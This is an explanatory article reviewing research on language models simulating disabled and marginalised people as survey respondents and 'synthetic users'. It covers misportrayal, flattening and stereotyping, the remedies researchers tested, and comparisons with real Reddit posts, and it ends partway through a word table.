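# Language models role-playing disabled and marginalised people: validity, harms and refusals

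## What it means for a model to speak as a disabled or marginalised person

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the voice of almost anyone a user describes, including a blind shopper, an autistic student, a Black voter or a refugee. Social scientists use the answers as survey data, designers use them to look for faults in products, trainers use them for staff practice, and entertainment companies build characters from them. Critics object that nobody with the identity has to take part, because the model composes the answer from patterns in its training text and whatever the user supplies.

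### A request and its answer

A designer might type, "You are a blind user. Try this sign-up form and tell me what goes wrong." The model receives this prompt and the form, as a screenshot or as code. Unless the designer has connected the model to a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud), it doesn't receive the output a blind user would work from. It responds with a few paragraphs in the first person, perhaps about an unlabelled button.

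*Bridging the Interpretation Gap in Accessibility Testing* (Koyama, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes faults Google's Accessibility Scanner finds in phone apps and has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, describe them as problems for a particular person. In one example, the model received a description of Ichiro, a 35-year-old in Japan with athetoid cerebral palsy, whose involuntary movements throw his taps off by about 40 pixels and who has little patience for errors. It was also given the fault, a "Follow" button 43 units high instead of the recommended 48. GPT-4o answered that Ichiro's touch might often land outside the button, that repeated failures could frustrate him, and that he might stop using the app.

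Almost everything in that answer about Ichiro comes from the prompt, which even states that his taps land outside buttons. That looks doubtful for this button. The scanner's coordinates make it 112 pixels high and 224 wide, so a tap aimed at the centre and off by 40 would still hit it, provided the tap error is measured in the same pixels. GPT-4o repeated the prompt's conclusion anyway. Koyama and colleagues checked their reports against the screenshots and asked twelve university students to compare the reports with raw error logs. The students found the reports more persuasive, which is useful if managers ignore error logs. Neither check tested whether a man with athetoid cerebral palsy would recognise himself in Ichiro.

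Newer models behave similarly. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) gave Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol descriptions of 56 real readers with low vision and asked them to read sentences in progressively smaller print as each reader would. For 50 of the 56, Gemini stopped within one chart line of the eye-chart score in the prompt, although the smallest print a person can read often differs from that score. Chen also told 14 models that they had 20/940 eyesight. At the matching level of blur, people could only guess what a photo showed, but the models still named 84 to 98 per cent of the photos correctly. When Chen instead asked the three commercial models to estimate how people would do, they predicted most of the loss. The models therefore had information about the effects of poor sight, but being told they had it did not make their own vision worse.

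The text describing Ichiro is a persona prompt, an instruction that tells a model to answer as a certain kind of person. A persona whose answers replace a human participant's is a synthetic participant, which companies call a "synthetic user". Koyama and colleagues' tool also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a chosen collection and gives them to the model before it answers. For Ichiro, the tool fetches the relevant clauses of his country's law from a database and adds them to the prompt. A developer can use the same method to give the model passages from interviews with disabled people, but the model still writes the reply.

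*The Personality Trap* (2026) lists studies of language models as stand-ins for people in psychology, political polling, economics, teaching, software engineering and market research. Their results are mixed. Enough companies now sell synthetic data that Esomar, a market-research association, has issued guidance for buyers.

### Four meanings of "faithful"

A simulation can match a group's average answer, match the spread of answers around that average, predict what one particular person would say, or just sound like a member of the group. Disputes about whether these systems "work" often arise because each side has a different one of these in mind.

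*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) defines the first three exactly. It splits each person's answer to a question into the average human answer and that person's deviation from it. Matching the average requires only that the mean prediction equal the human mean. Matching the spread requires the predictions to have the same distribution around that mean as human answers do. Predicting individuals requires each person's predicted deviation to match their actual deviation.

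An invented example shows how much these can differ. Ten blind people rate a form from 1 (impossible to complete) to 5 (easy), and two simulations produce ratings for the same ten people.

| | Ratings, first person to tenth | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten blind users | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Simulation A | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Simulation B | 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

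Simulation A gets the average exactly right but would badly mislead the designer, because three of the ten people cannot complete the form and in A everyone can. Simulation B has the right number of people unable to complete it, but they are the wrong people, so a designer who asked them what went wrong would learn nothing reliable.

Real simulations fail in both ways. In three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the model's answers to a typical question spread only 49 to 63 per cent as widely as the human answers. In the fourth, an American election survey, the spread almost matched the human one, but the model still predicted individuals poorly. Across all four, the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations ranged from 1.8 to 10.8 per cent. Giving every person the average human answer scored better than the model in every dataset. GPT-5 and Gemini 3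 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1 in the one dataset where they could be compared.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found that simulated people gave more typical answers than the real people they were based on. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to build 14,000 synthetic respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey. The synthetic answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for a given profile, while the real participants' answers correlated only 0.44. The synthetic answers correlated just 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the actual person behind each profile. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports a related distortion, in which synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.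 These findings come from surveys of the general population, so they indicate how persona prompting behaves but don't measure how well it portrays blind or autistic people.

How much the missing spread matters depends on the task. Of the 52 studies that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 tested only the average, which may be enough for a company choosing between two toothpastes. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, John Horton argues that market research is essentially a prediction problem and that organisations should consider simulating their decisions before making them. Accessibility testing, however, is meant to find the people for whom a product fails, and an average hides them.

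Sounding right is the easiest of the four to achieve and probably the least informative. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which coined the term "silicon samples" for simulated survey respondents, made it one of four criteria for a usable simulation. The researchers gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, short first-person backstories drawn from real survey participants ("Racially, I am white. I am male") and had it list four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's were written by people. The paper does not claim that a model can simulate a specific individual. A four-word list is an easy test, but longer texts pass too. In a study described in Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*, readers judged GPT-3's accounts of experiencing video games as art more humanlike than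 accounts by humans. A text can evidently do well on this measure by fitting what the reader expects. If the reader is sighted and the supposed author is blind, those are a sighted person's expectations, so an answer can sound authentic and still be a misportrayal, closer to what outsiders imagine than to what members of the group say.

### Personas and blindfolds

Design teams were creating fictional users, called design personas, long before they had chatbots. A design persona is a realistic character who represents a segment of users, and its main use is to stop engineers from designing for themselves. An ability-based persona describes what someone can do and which assistive tools they use, instead of the age and income that a marketing persona would give.

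The UK's Government Digital Service created a set of accessibility personas in 2017, among them Pawel, who has Asperger's, and Simone, who is dyslexic. *Using persona profiles to test accessibility* (Government Digital Service, 2019) explains that each of the seven personas has a computer login that imitates the persona's condition and sets up their tools. Team members spend 50 minutes attempting tasks as their persona and 10 minutes comparing the problems they met. The service recommends this as a quick way to catch faults early, but warns that it does not replace testing with real users.

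Commenting on a later post, the Government Digital Service's *Remote accessibility persona testing* (2021), Mike Hughes objected to Claudia, the partially sighted persona, because she uses a screen magnifier. He wrote that most people with low vision use no assistive technology and that a persona like Claudia feeds the suspicion that anyone without a visible aid is faking their impairment. Anika Henke replied for the team that over 70 per cent of respondents in one low-vision survey used magnification software, but conceded that the survey probably overrepresented skilled users. Another persona, Ron, has cataracts and uses no aids. Henke added that seven personas could never cover everyone and that a hundred would be unworkable. Both had a point, but they lacked good data on how many people with low vision use magnifiers.

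Eric Bailey, who writes on digital accessibility, rejects the whole format: "Let's call inclusive personas what they are: Stereotypes." One of Bailey's reasons is that other organisations copy the personas without the research and caveats behind them. Bailey also points out that personas tend to pair each condition with one device, whereas some disabled people switch between several, some use none, and many are not experts in the ones they have. Bailey wants research done with disabled people, and preferably led by them. This criticism is more pressing for a chatbot, because a model playing Claudia will answer any question, including ones nobody researched, whereas a poster of her contains only what her makers wrote.

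The login profiles belong to an older practice, the disability simulation, in which non-disabled people imitate an impairment with a blindfold, earplugs or a borrowed wheelchair. Teachers like these exercises because they are supposed to build empathy, but their results in experiments have been poor. Silverman (2017), in *Disability Simulations*, describes tests in which sighted students were randomly assigned to do simple tasks with or without a blindfold. Afterwards, about half of the blindfolded students thought blind people have trouble living independently, compared with about a third of the others. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, explain that a simulation has this effect because it shows the first clumsy minutes of being disabled and none of the adaptation that follows.

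*Crip For A Day* (Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb, 2017) reports two experiments in which students simulated disabilities. The first had 60 students and covered dyslexia, hearing impairment and mobility impairment. The second had 50 students and replaced mobility impairment with low vision. Afterwards, participants felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless. They also felt warmer towards disabled people, which is a kind of empathy, but their attitudes about interacting with disabled people did not improve. In the second experiment, they expressed more pity and more discomfort about such contact.

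These are small studies of students, and *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs* (Ma and Mak, 2022) describes the wider evidence as equivocal. The design of the exercise seems to matter. Silverman had therapy students learn to transfer into a wheelchair and to make a sandwich with their weaker hand and suitable aids. Afterwards, the students rated people with those impairments as happier and healthier than they had before. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one, but the result fits the explanation about adaptation.

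None of this transfers directly to chatbots, since a designer who reads a simulated complaint doesn't wear a blindfold or feel panic. But the unearned confidence may carry over. Nario-Redmond and colleagues' participants reported a better understanding of what disability is like after a few minutes of an experience unlike it. Beckefeld and Detjen (2026) make the connection explicitly in *NeuroDivSim*. In their design tool, a language model writes an editable description of a task and its setting, fixed rules handle the remaining steps, and the tool never speaks as a neurodivergent person.

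### Where the disability is

A partially sighted author at the University of Technology Sydney refuses to blindfold students and instead teaches them to use a screen reader, calling this "a solution focused on the environment, not the body". The quote reflects the difference between the medical and social models of disability. In the medical model, disability is a defect in a person's body or mind, to be treated or compensated for. In the social model, disability is distinct from impairment and results from barriers that other people have created, such as stairs, unlabelled buttons and employers' assumptions.

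Persona prompts lean towards the medical model, largely because of how they are written. "You have low vision" names a condition and encourages the language model to list the resulting problems. Ichiro's profile consists mostly of a diagnosis, a motor error and a short temper. Koyama and colleagues describe these deficits before turning to the button and the law it may break, which is closer to the social model.

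### Being misdescribed and not being asked

A portrayal can harm a group by changing how other people see it, as when an exercise leaves students doubting that blind people can live alone. This can happen even in a training course or a game where nobody would have consulted the group anyway. A portrayal can also harm a group by leading people to stop consulting its members. An accurate portrayal can do this too, perhaps more easily than a bad one, because it gives a team a better excuse to skip the interviews.

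William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University led a review of 13 papers and reports and three commercial products that replace human participants with language models or propose to. According to Scientific American, the proposed benefits are speed, lower cost, less risk to participants and more diversity, since models could simulate vulnerable people who might not come forward. The argument about risk has some force, because a study of suicide could distress the people it recruits. But wrong answers about these groups could also end up shaping treatment or policy. Agnew and colleagues concluded that the substitution conflicts with the values of representing, including and understanding the people under study. A better model would not resolve the conflict with inclusion, because those people would still not be taking part.

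Comparing simulated answers with human ones can expose a bad portrayal, but it cannot show whether a team has cancelled its interviews with real people. Feeling informed about a group also does not seem to make people more eager to consult its members. In Nario-Redmond and colleagues' second experiment, students were no more willing to interview disabled students for a project on accessibility after disability simulations than before. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) warns that unvalidated simulations could be used to bypass real participants, and recommends them only for refining a study and spotting its risks.

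## A comparison with 3,200 people across 16 identities

Researchers need answers from both blind and sighted people to tell whether a model playing a blind person sounds like blind people or like sighted people's idea of them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, collected both kinds of answers for 16 identities. They asked 1,600 Americans to answer questions as members of a group and another 1,600 to answer in the role of a group they did not belong to, then put the same questions to four language models. For several groups, including people with impaired vision, the models' answers were closer to the imitators' than to the members'. For nearly all the groups, the models' answers also varied less than the members' did.

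### Groups, questions and models

Two of the 16 identities were disabilities (ADD or ADHD, and impaired vision). The others were people without disabilities, three racial groups (Black, White and Asian), three genders (women, men and non-binary people), the four combinations of Black or White with man or woman, and three generations (Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z). For each identity, Wang and colleagues hired 100 people who had it and 100 who didn't through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

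Wang and colleagues ran four models in July and August 2023. Two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The others were small open models, Meta's Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, whose maker had removed moralising answers from its training data. The models got prompts such as "Speak from the perspective of a person with ADD or ADHD living in America", and each gave 100 answers to each question for each identity.

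There were nine kinds of question. One was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two were about political topics that an American election survey suggested would divide the groups most, which for the disability groups were immigration and climate change. Three were annotation tasks, in which people of different races judged whether messages were toxic and people of different genders rewrote gloomy messages in a positive light. Nobody answered these as a disabled person. The last three were given only to the models and tested how varied their ideas were, for instance about the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities.

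Most earlier comparisons used multiple-choice questions, which can hide a bad portrayal because a model may pick the same option as a blind person for a reason no blind person would give. Wang and colleagues asked for free text, usually four or five sentences. To get simpler answers they could count, they also had the human participants place their own answers on a five-point scale and had GPT-3.5 place the models' answers on it. The five-point results are a little unreliable, since people and GPT-3.5 may not use the scale in the same way.

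### Closer to the imitators

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to how rarely online text records who wrote it. A blind person's review of a kettle looks much like anyone else's. The words "blind person" appear mostly where someone is discussing blindness, and the writer may well be a sighted journalist or relative. A prompt containing the label therefore steers the model towards text about the group, which people outside the group may have written.

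Their main test of this uses Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each of the model's answers, they found the closest answer from a member and the closest from an outsider, and compared the two distances.

Suppose Sentence-BERT gave each answer a single number instead of hundreds. Suppose also that three blind people's answers got 10, 25 and 60, answers from three sighted people imitating them got 40, 75 and 90, and three answers from the model got 72, 79 and 80.

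| Model's answer | Distance to nearest member | Distance to nearest outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 12 | 3 |
| 79 | 19 | 4 |
| 80 | 20 | 5 |
| Mean | 17 | 4 |

The means differ by 13. Welch's t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, divides this difference by its standard error (about 2.6). The resulting t-statistic is about 5. A positive value means the model is closer to the outsiders.

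A single answer can overturn the test's result. If a fourth blind person's answer came out at 78, the mean distance to the nearest member would fall from 17 to 3, and the model would look more like a member. Averaging the distances to all the answers is steadier. On that measure, the model is 45 from the members and 18 from the outsiders, and the extra answer would only reduce the 45 to 35. Wang and colleagues used both methods, repeated them with shared words and word pairs instead of meanings, and added two comparisons on the five-point scale.

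Six measures and four models make 24 comparisons for the question about life in the group and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows how many times the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Persona | "What is it like to be…" (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

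On the political questions, the Generation Z persona (27) and the woman persona (26) also leaned towards the outsiders. The annotation tasks showed no such effect, but there was little chance of one appearing because people of different identities gave much the same answers.

For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it attributed its different view to "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Another simulated answer included an apology for being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", but sighted people who live far from the border can't observe it either. The first explanation also doesn't fit everyone in the impaired-vision category, which includes people with low vision and colour-blind people, since a colour-blind person can see a crowd in a photograph.

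Wang and colleagues do not name ADHD among the personas that are misportrayed. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test only measures which group of humans a model resembles more, so a persona that resembled neither group would pass. Their theory suggests that ADHD might fare better because people who have it write a lot online about having it, but they did not test this.

They explain the pattern across the other groups in a similar way. White people seldom remark on being White, so others may have written much of the text that mentions Whiteness. Outsiders often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. This is a plausible hypothesis, but testing it would mean counting who wrote the training text about each group, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text.

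The six measures overlap heavily, so the 18 results out of 24 are not separate confirmations. The human members and outsiders also did not always differ much from each other. In many cases the difference was not statistically significant, and it was clearest for Black people and Black women. A model's resemblance to outsiders is a small fault when those outsiders imitate the group well.

Some of the human answers probably came from chatbots. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers to the "what is it like" question and estimated how many participants in each had used a language model. The estimates were 8 for people imitating women and 0 for women, and 6 for people imitating non-binary people and 2 for non-binary people. The researchers kept the suspect answers because they found no reliable way to filter them out. Chatbot answers tend to resemble each other, and one similar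 answer is enough to affect the nearest-neighbour measures. Some of the apparent misportrayal of non-binary people could therefore come from GPT's answers matching GPT-written answers in the human data. The eight sets did not include the impaired-vision answers, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

The finding on impaired vision still held on most measures for the question that depends most on experience, and another result supports it. On the race and race-and-gender questions, outsiders tended to think that members found life in America harder than members said they did, and the models exaggerated the difficulty even more. Wang and colleagues connect this with a history of people speaking for others. Their example is autism, where relatives and carers have pressed for medical treatment while autistic people's requests for accommodation and less stigma went unheard.

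### A hundred similar answers

Flattening was more widespread than misportrayal. For nearly every model, identity and measure of variety, the simulated answers varied less than the members' answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the least varied answers, typically using only three of the scale's five points in 100 answers.

The clearest example is again the non-binary persona, for which the models repeatedly described the hardship of having one's pronouns ignored, as though all non-binary people used "they". Someone who relied on the models would not learn that there are people like the real participant who wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

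Wang and colleagues argue that training models with cross-entropy loss discourages a wide range of answers because it rewards likely text. During training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next.

As it stands, that argument is too quick. Suppose 70 per cent of writers finish a sentence with "difficult" and 30 per cent with "fine", and the model gives "difficult" a probability of q. Its average penalty is

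−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is exactly 0.7. A model that put everything on "difficult" would suffer an infinite penalty the first time somebody wrote "fine". Cross-entropy therefore rewards a model for matching the real spread, and a perfectly trained one would write "fine" three times in ten.

Real models are not perfectly trained, and the web text that follows the words "as a blind person" may express a narrower range of views than blind people hold. But the later stages of training are a more likely cause of the flatness. After a model has learned from web text, developers usually train it further on human ratings of its answers. If raters prefer one kind of answer, this training rewards giving that kind nearly every time. Wang and colleagues attribute the GPT models' particular flatness to this stage, called alignment. It can't be the whole explanation, because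 Wizard Vicuna was also flatter than people.

### When the label becomes the explanation

The third failure, essentialising, starts with the prompt. If it identifies a person only as a Black woman, everything distinctive in the answer has to come from that fact. GPT-4 opened some replies in this role with "Hey sis" and "Oh, honey", and used "Hey buddy" when role-playing a White man. The border answer has the same fault because it bases an opinion on immigration on a person's eyesight. Overall, the models' answers varied more between identities than the human members' answers or the outsiders' imitations did.

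Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, offer a way to measure this. They compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with real answers to an American survey and an international one. For each question they calculated η² (eta-squared), the share of the variation in answers that a person's group accounts for:

η² = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups).

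Political views accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation (η²) in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 per cent among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the human figure was about 1.5 per cent and the highest simulated figure was about 67 per cent. These gaps were unusually large. On the median American question, when the models gave a single answer, their η² exceeded the human figure by only 3 to 8 percentage points.

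Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of flattening, by which they mean that differences *between* groups disappear. Wang and colleagues measured a different kind of flattening, the lack of variety *within* each group. The two findings are compatible, and the lack of variety within groups may even produce the result Chen and colleagues report. Take a question with 1 unit of variation between groups and 9 within them, so that η² is 0.1. If a model keeps every group's average right but shrinks the variation within groups to 1 unit, η² rises to 0.5. Group membership then appears to explain half the variation in answers, even though the model has not exaggerated the differences between the groups' averages.

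Some of the findings are harder to explain by lost variety. When the researchers asked which group held a view most strongly, the models named the wrong group in half of the American cases and in most of the international ones. A company that used the models to decide whom a product should serve would often have picked the wrong people. However, none of the prompts mentioned disability.

### Names, temperature and star signs

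Wang and colleagues do not reject all simulation, for instance in pilot studies, and they tested three ways of making it less misleading.

Names may work better than labels such as "Black man" if the problem with the labels is that outsiders write them, because people's names often appear next to what they have written themselves. Wang and colleagues replaced the labels for Black and White men and women with names such as Darnell Pierre and Emily Miller. The answers for Black men and women generally moved closer to what members of those groups had said, with exceptions including Black men on Llama-2. The names helped less for White men and women. The wording of the instruction changed along with the label, so the names may not account for all of the difference.

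Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found something similar with five newer open models and 15 combinations of gender with race or ethnicity. Names led to fewer stereotyped self-descriptions than explicit labels did. So did an interview format, in which the prompt shows someone being asked about their identity and answering. Both methods also brought the simulated answers closer to real survey results, which suggests that the effect of names isn't only due to the model ignoring them. Non-binary personas still had the least varied self-descriptions of any gender.

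This remedy doesn't work for disability, because no surname suggests that a person is blind or has ADHD. Wang and colleagues note that the same is true of non-binary people, so names cannot help two of the groups that their models misportrayed most consistently.

The second remedy, meant to reduce flattening, was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1.4, two words with probabilities of 70% and 30% shift to roughly 65% and 35%, a modest gain in variety. But a nonsense word that had one chance in 1,000 becomes about six times as likely, and this risk recurs with every word in the answer.

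At a temperature of 1.2, GPT-4's answers were still less varied than people's. At 1.4, they first matched people's on one measure of variety, the share of unusual words and word pairs, but by then they included strings such as "fon resir' potions". They were still less varied on the three measures that depend more on meaning. Wizard Vicuna stayed coherent at higher temperatures than GPT-4 but became incoherent by 1.8.

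The third remedy is for people who want a wide range of ideas but do not need them to represent anybody. Wang and colleagues tried prompting with Myers-Briggs personality types, political leanings, star signs and short invented biographies. Race, gender, age and disability did not produce the widest range in any of the four models. The biographies usually did best, although one measure overstated their range because the models kept repeating details from the biography.

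This is a good argument against adding "a Black woman" to a prompt just to get more varied ideas from a brainstorm. It applies less to accessibility work, which aims to find particular problems that particular people have. A model playing a cat owner whose star sign is Gemini may produce many fresh ideas about a sign-up form but miss that a screen reader can't read it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people in different social positions may foresee different harms, and they treat such cases as attempts at representation, which must be tested for misportrayal and flattening.

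Another option is to ask the model about a group's members instead of asking it to role-play one. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models from several families what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the estimates with the judgments of at least 50 people from each group. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single human's estimate, even when the human belonged to the group. It was also about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own verdicts.

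That last result is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose 40 per cent of a group finds a comment toxic. If we estimate that figure from one member's yes or no, the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If we average the answers of four members, it is 0.06. A model whose estimate is wrong by 24 percentage points does as well as those four people. But many labelling projects can't afford more than four people per comment, so the model may be the better choice. Toxicity ratings are also the kind of task in which Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal. Amin and colleagues would keep human judges for rare or very specific groups, and wherever people have a claim to take part.

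Asking a model about a group can also produce stereotypes. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-4o mini and a Llama 3.2 model gave their associations with various prompts. When the models answered as a member of a group, their associations varied little between groups. When they predicted a group's associations, the results were polarised and highly stereotyped, and differed from both what people said about themselves and what people predicted about others. Amin and colleagues may have got better results because they asked for percentages, which leave less room for invention than open answers.

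### Would a newer model do better?

Wang and colleagues predict that newer models will not easily overcome misportrayal and flattening as long as developers keep training them to predict online text that seldom identifies its authors. They make exceptions for models that learn from human feedback during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and for models trained on text that records its author's identity. The prediction still applies to models that get feedback training after pretraining, as GPT-4 did. Most chatbots have had this later training, which could reduce one failure while making another worse, so the prediction is hard to test cleanly.

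The newer evidence gives little reason to expect that model size alone will help. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the larger Llama and Claude models each exaggerated the importance of identity more than the smaller model from the same family. Lutz and colleagues got their best simulations from OLMo-2-7B, which is about a tenth the size of the Llama model it outperformed.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of flattening in newer models. Xiao and colleagues gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, occupation, disability status and hobbies. The models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and Xiao and colleagues compared the results with those of 2,058 real Americans. The simulated populations differed from the human one in several ways, and the personas were not 1,144 distinct characters.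 Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse.

They measured it by coverage, clustering and complexity. Coverage measures how much of the human range the personas reach. Each real person has a neighbourhood, centred on their answers and just large enough to include a fixed number of other real people. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one simulated person. The clustering score is about 0.5 when people are scattered at random and approaches 1 when they bunch together. Complexity estimates the number of independent ways in which neighbouring people can differ.

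| | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Any one of these scores can mislead on its own. The people played by MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, are highly varied, but its coverage is only 0.06 and most of them resemble nobody in the human sample. CoSER-Llama-8B, also built for role-play, chose the neutral middle answer 84 per cent of the time.

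Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, but this added little coverage. Extra training on fictional characters reduced coverage, from 0.47 in the original Llama model to 0.16 in CoSER-Llama-8B. The models that followed their personas most closely also turned them into caricatures. Personas described as high on a trait differed from those described as low by more than 6 standard deviations, and by 13.7 in Qwen3-32B. Xiao and colleagues compare this with ordinary differences between human groups, which are usually below 0.5, but the two aren't directly comparable. The top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed trait already differ by about 4, which the models also exceed, though by a smaller factor.

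In written self-introductions, the models mentioned a persona's gender 89 per cent of the time and its social class only 23 per cent. Xiao and colleagues give no figure for disability. One model refused to play some personas with an intellectual disability. None of the eight models they tested was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. They consider alignment a plausible cause of the collapse but could not confirm this because all eight models had already been aligned.

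Results for commercial models are mixed. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* tested how well Gemini 3 Flash and the open model Qwen 3 Omni predicted 673 people's ratings of short videos. Both models predicted a difference between younger and older viewers that the real viewers did not show, and both understated a real difference between women and men. A single model on a single task can therefore exaggerate the effect of one identity and understate that of another, so a correction that pushed all groups further apart or closer together would fix one error but worsen the other.

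*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers disability directly. In a study of stereotypes, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues asked 193 people and five open models to rate 50 intersectional groups, such as Black transgender women. The models rated marginalised groups more negatively than the people did, and privileged groups more positively. The typical gap between human and simulated ratings was 1.5 to 2 times the baseline, which they calculated from differences within the human ratings.

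They also checked whether the models were equally faithful for every group, using a ratio that should stay above four-fifths, a threshold also used in American rules on job discrimination. All five models fell below it on disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. But this check concerns what people think of disabled people, not what disabled people say, so a model could pass by exactly reproducing the annotators' prejudices.

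None of these newer studies repeats Wang and colleagues' central step, comparing a model's answers with those of members of a group and of outsiders imitating them. Repeating it would be expensive because Wang and colleagues released only the models' answers. Their consent form did not allow them to release the people's. Anyone who wants to know whether a current model still describes blindness as a sighted person imagines it will have to recruit both groups again.

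## Simulated posts by disabled people set beside real Reddit posts

Researchers can compare simulated posts with what disabled people have already written on public forums, which avoids the cost of recruiting participants. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared about 1,250 posts by disabled Reddit users with 1,080 posts that three language models wrote as disabled people. Nearly all the simulated posts were positive, while slightly more than half of the real ones were negative. The comparison is good evidence of how models write when a prompt gives them little more than a diagnosis, but weaker evidence of how disabled people feel, because people go to these forums for particular reasons.

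### Thirty-six prompts and six forums

Every prompt told the model to imagine being a certain person and to write a social media post that combined a self-introduction with one other task. The person had autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or simply "a disability". The other task was to share experiences of the disability, the day's emotions, the day's thoughts or the day's activities, to ask the community a question, or to comment on the day's events. These six personas and six tasks made 36 prompts. Bombieri and colleagues gave each prompt ten times to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B, all released in 2023 or 2024, which produced 360 posts per model.

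The real posts came from Reddit's forums on disability in general (352 posts), depression (204), cerebral palsy (183), autism (174), deafness (171) and blindness (165). Mixtral picked out first-person posts whose writers mentioned their own disability, which excluded posts by relatives and doctors. Three people then checked a sample by hand.

Bombieri and colleagues scored the posts in three ways. For sentiment they used VADER, a program that adds up ratings for a post's positive and negative words, adjusts for negation and emphasis, and squeezes the total, s, into a score between −1 and 1:

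score = s ÷ √(s² + 15).

A post counted as positive above 0.05 and as negative below −0.05. These thresholds are easy to cross, since word scores totalling 0.2 are enough and "good" alone scores 1.9. A post about a miserable week can therefore count as positive if it ends with a few grateful sentences.

The researchers measured emotions with EmoLex, a dictionary that links words to eight emotions, including joy, trust, fear and sadness. If a post has 20 emotion words and EmoLex links five of them to sadness, the post's sadness score is 25 per cent. EmoLex ignores context, so "not happy" counts towards joy. To measure depression, they used the best classifier from a 2022 research competition, which sorts posts into those with no signs, moderate signs or severe signs. These labels describe the text and are not diagnoses.

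### Grateful, proud and hardly ever depressed

GPT-4o-mini's simulated posts were 99.7 per cent positive. Gemini had the lowest share of positive posts among the three models, at 96.4 per cent. On Reddit, 53 per cent of the real posts were negative and nearly all the rest were positive.

The classifier found signs of depression in 47 per cent of the Reddit posts, and in 20 per cent the signs were severe. It found none in GPT-4o-mini's posts, and moderate signs in one of Mixtral's and about 15 of Gemini's. According to an earlier workshop paper on the same data, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher's *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities* (2025), these posts all came from personas with depression. Each model wrote only 60 posts as a depressed person, so about a quarter of Gemini's posts for these personas showed signs of depression, which is much better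 than its overall figure suggests. Only one of the other two models' 120 posts for these personas did.

Bombieri and colleagues also looked for the words that best separate simulated posts from real ones. For each word, they calculated a z-score by dividing the difference between its log-odds in the two sets by the standard error of that difference. They treated z-scores above 1.96 as significant. The words below all scored above this threshold and are linked to an emotion in EmoLex.

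| | More typical of simulated posts | More typical of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | share, community, unique, inclusion, love | job, pain, school, disabled, worse |
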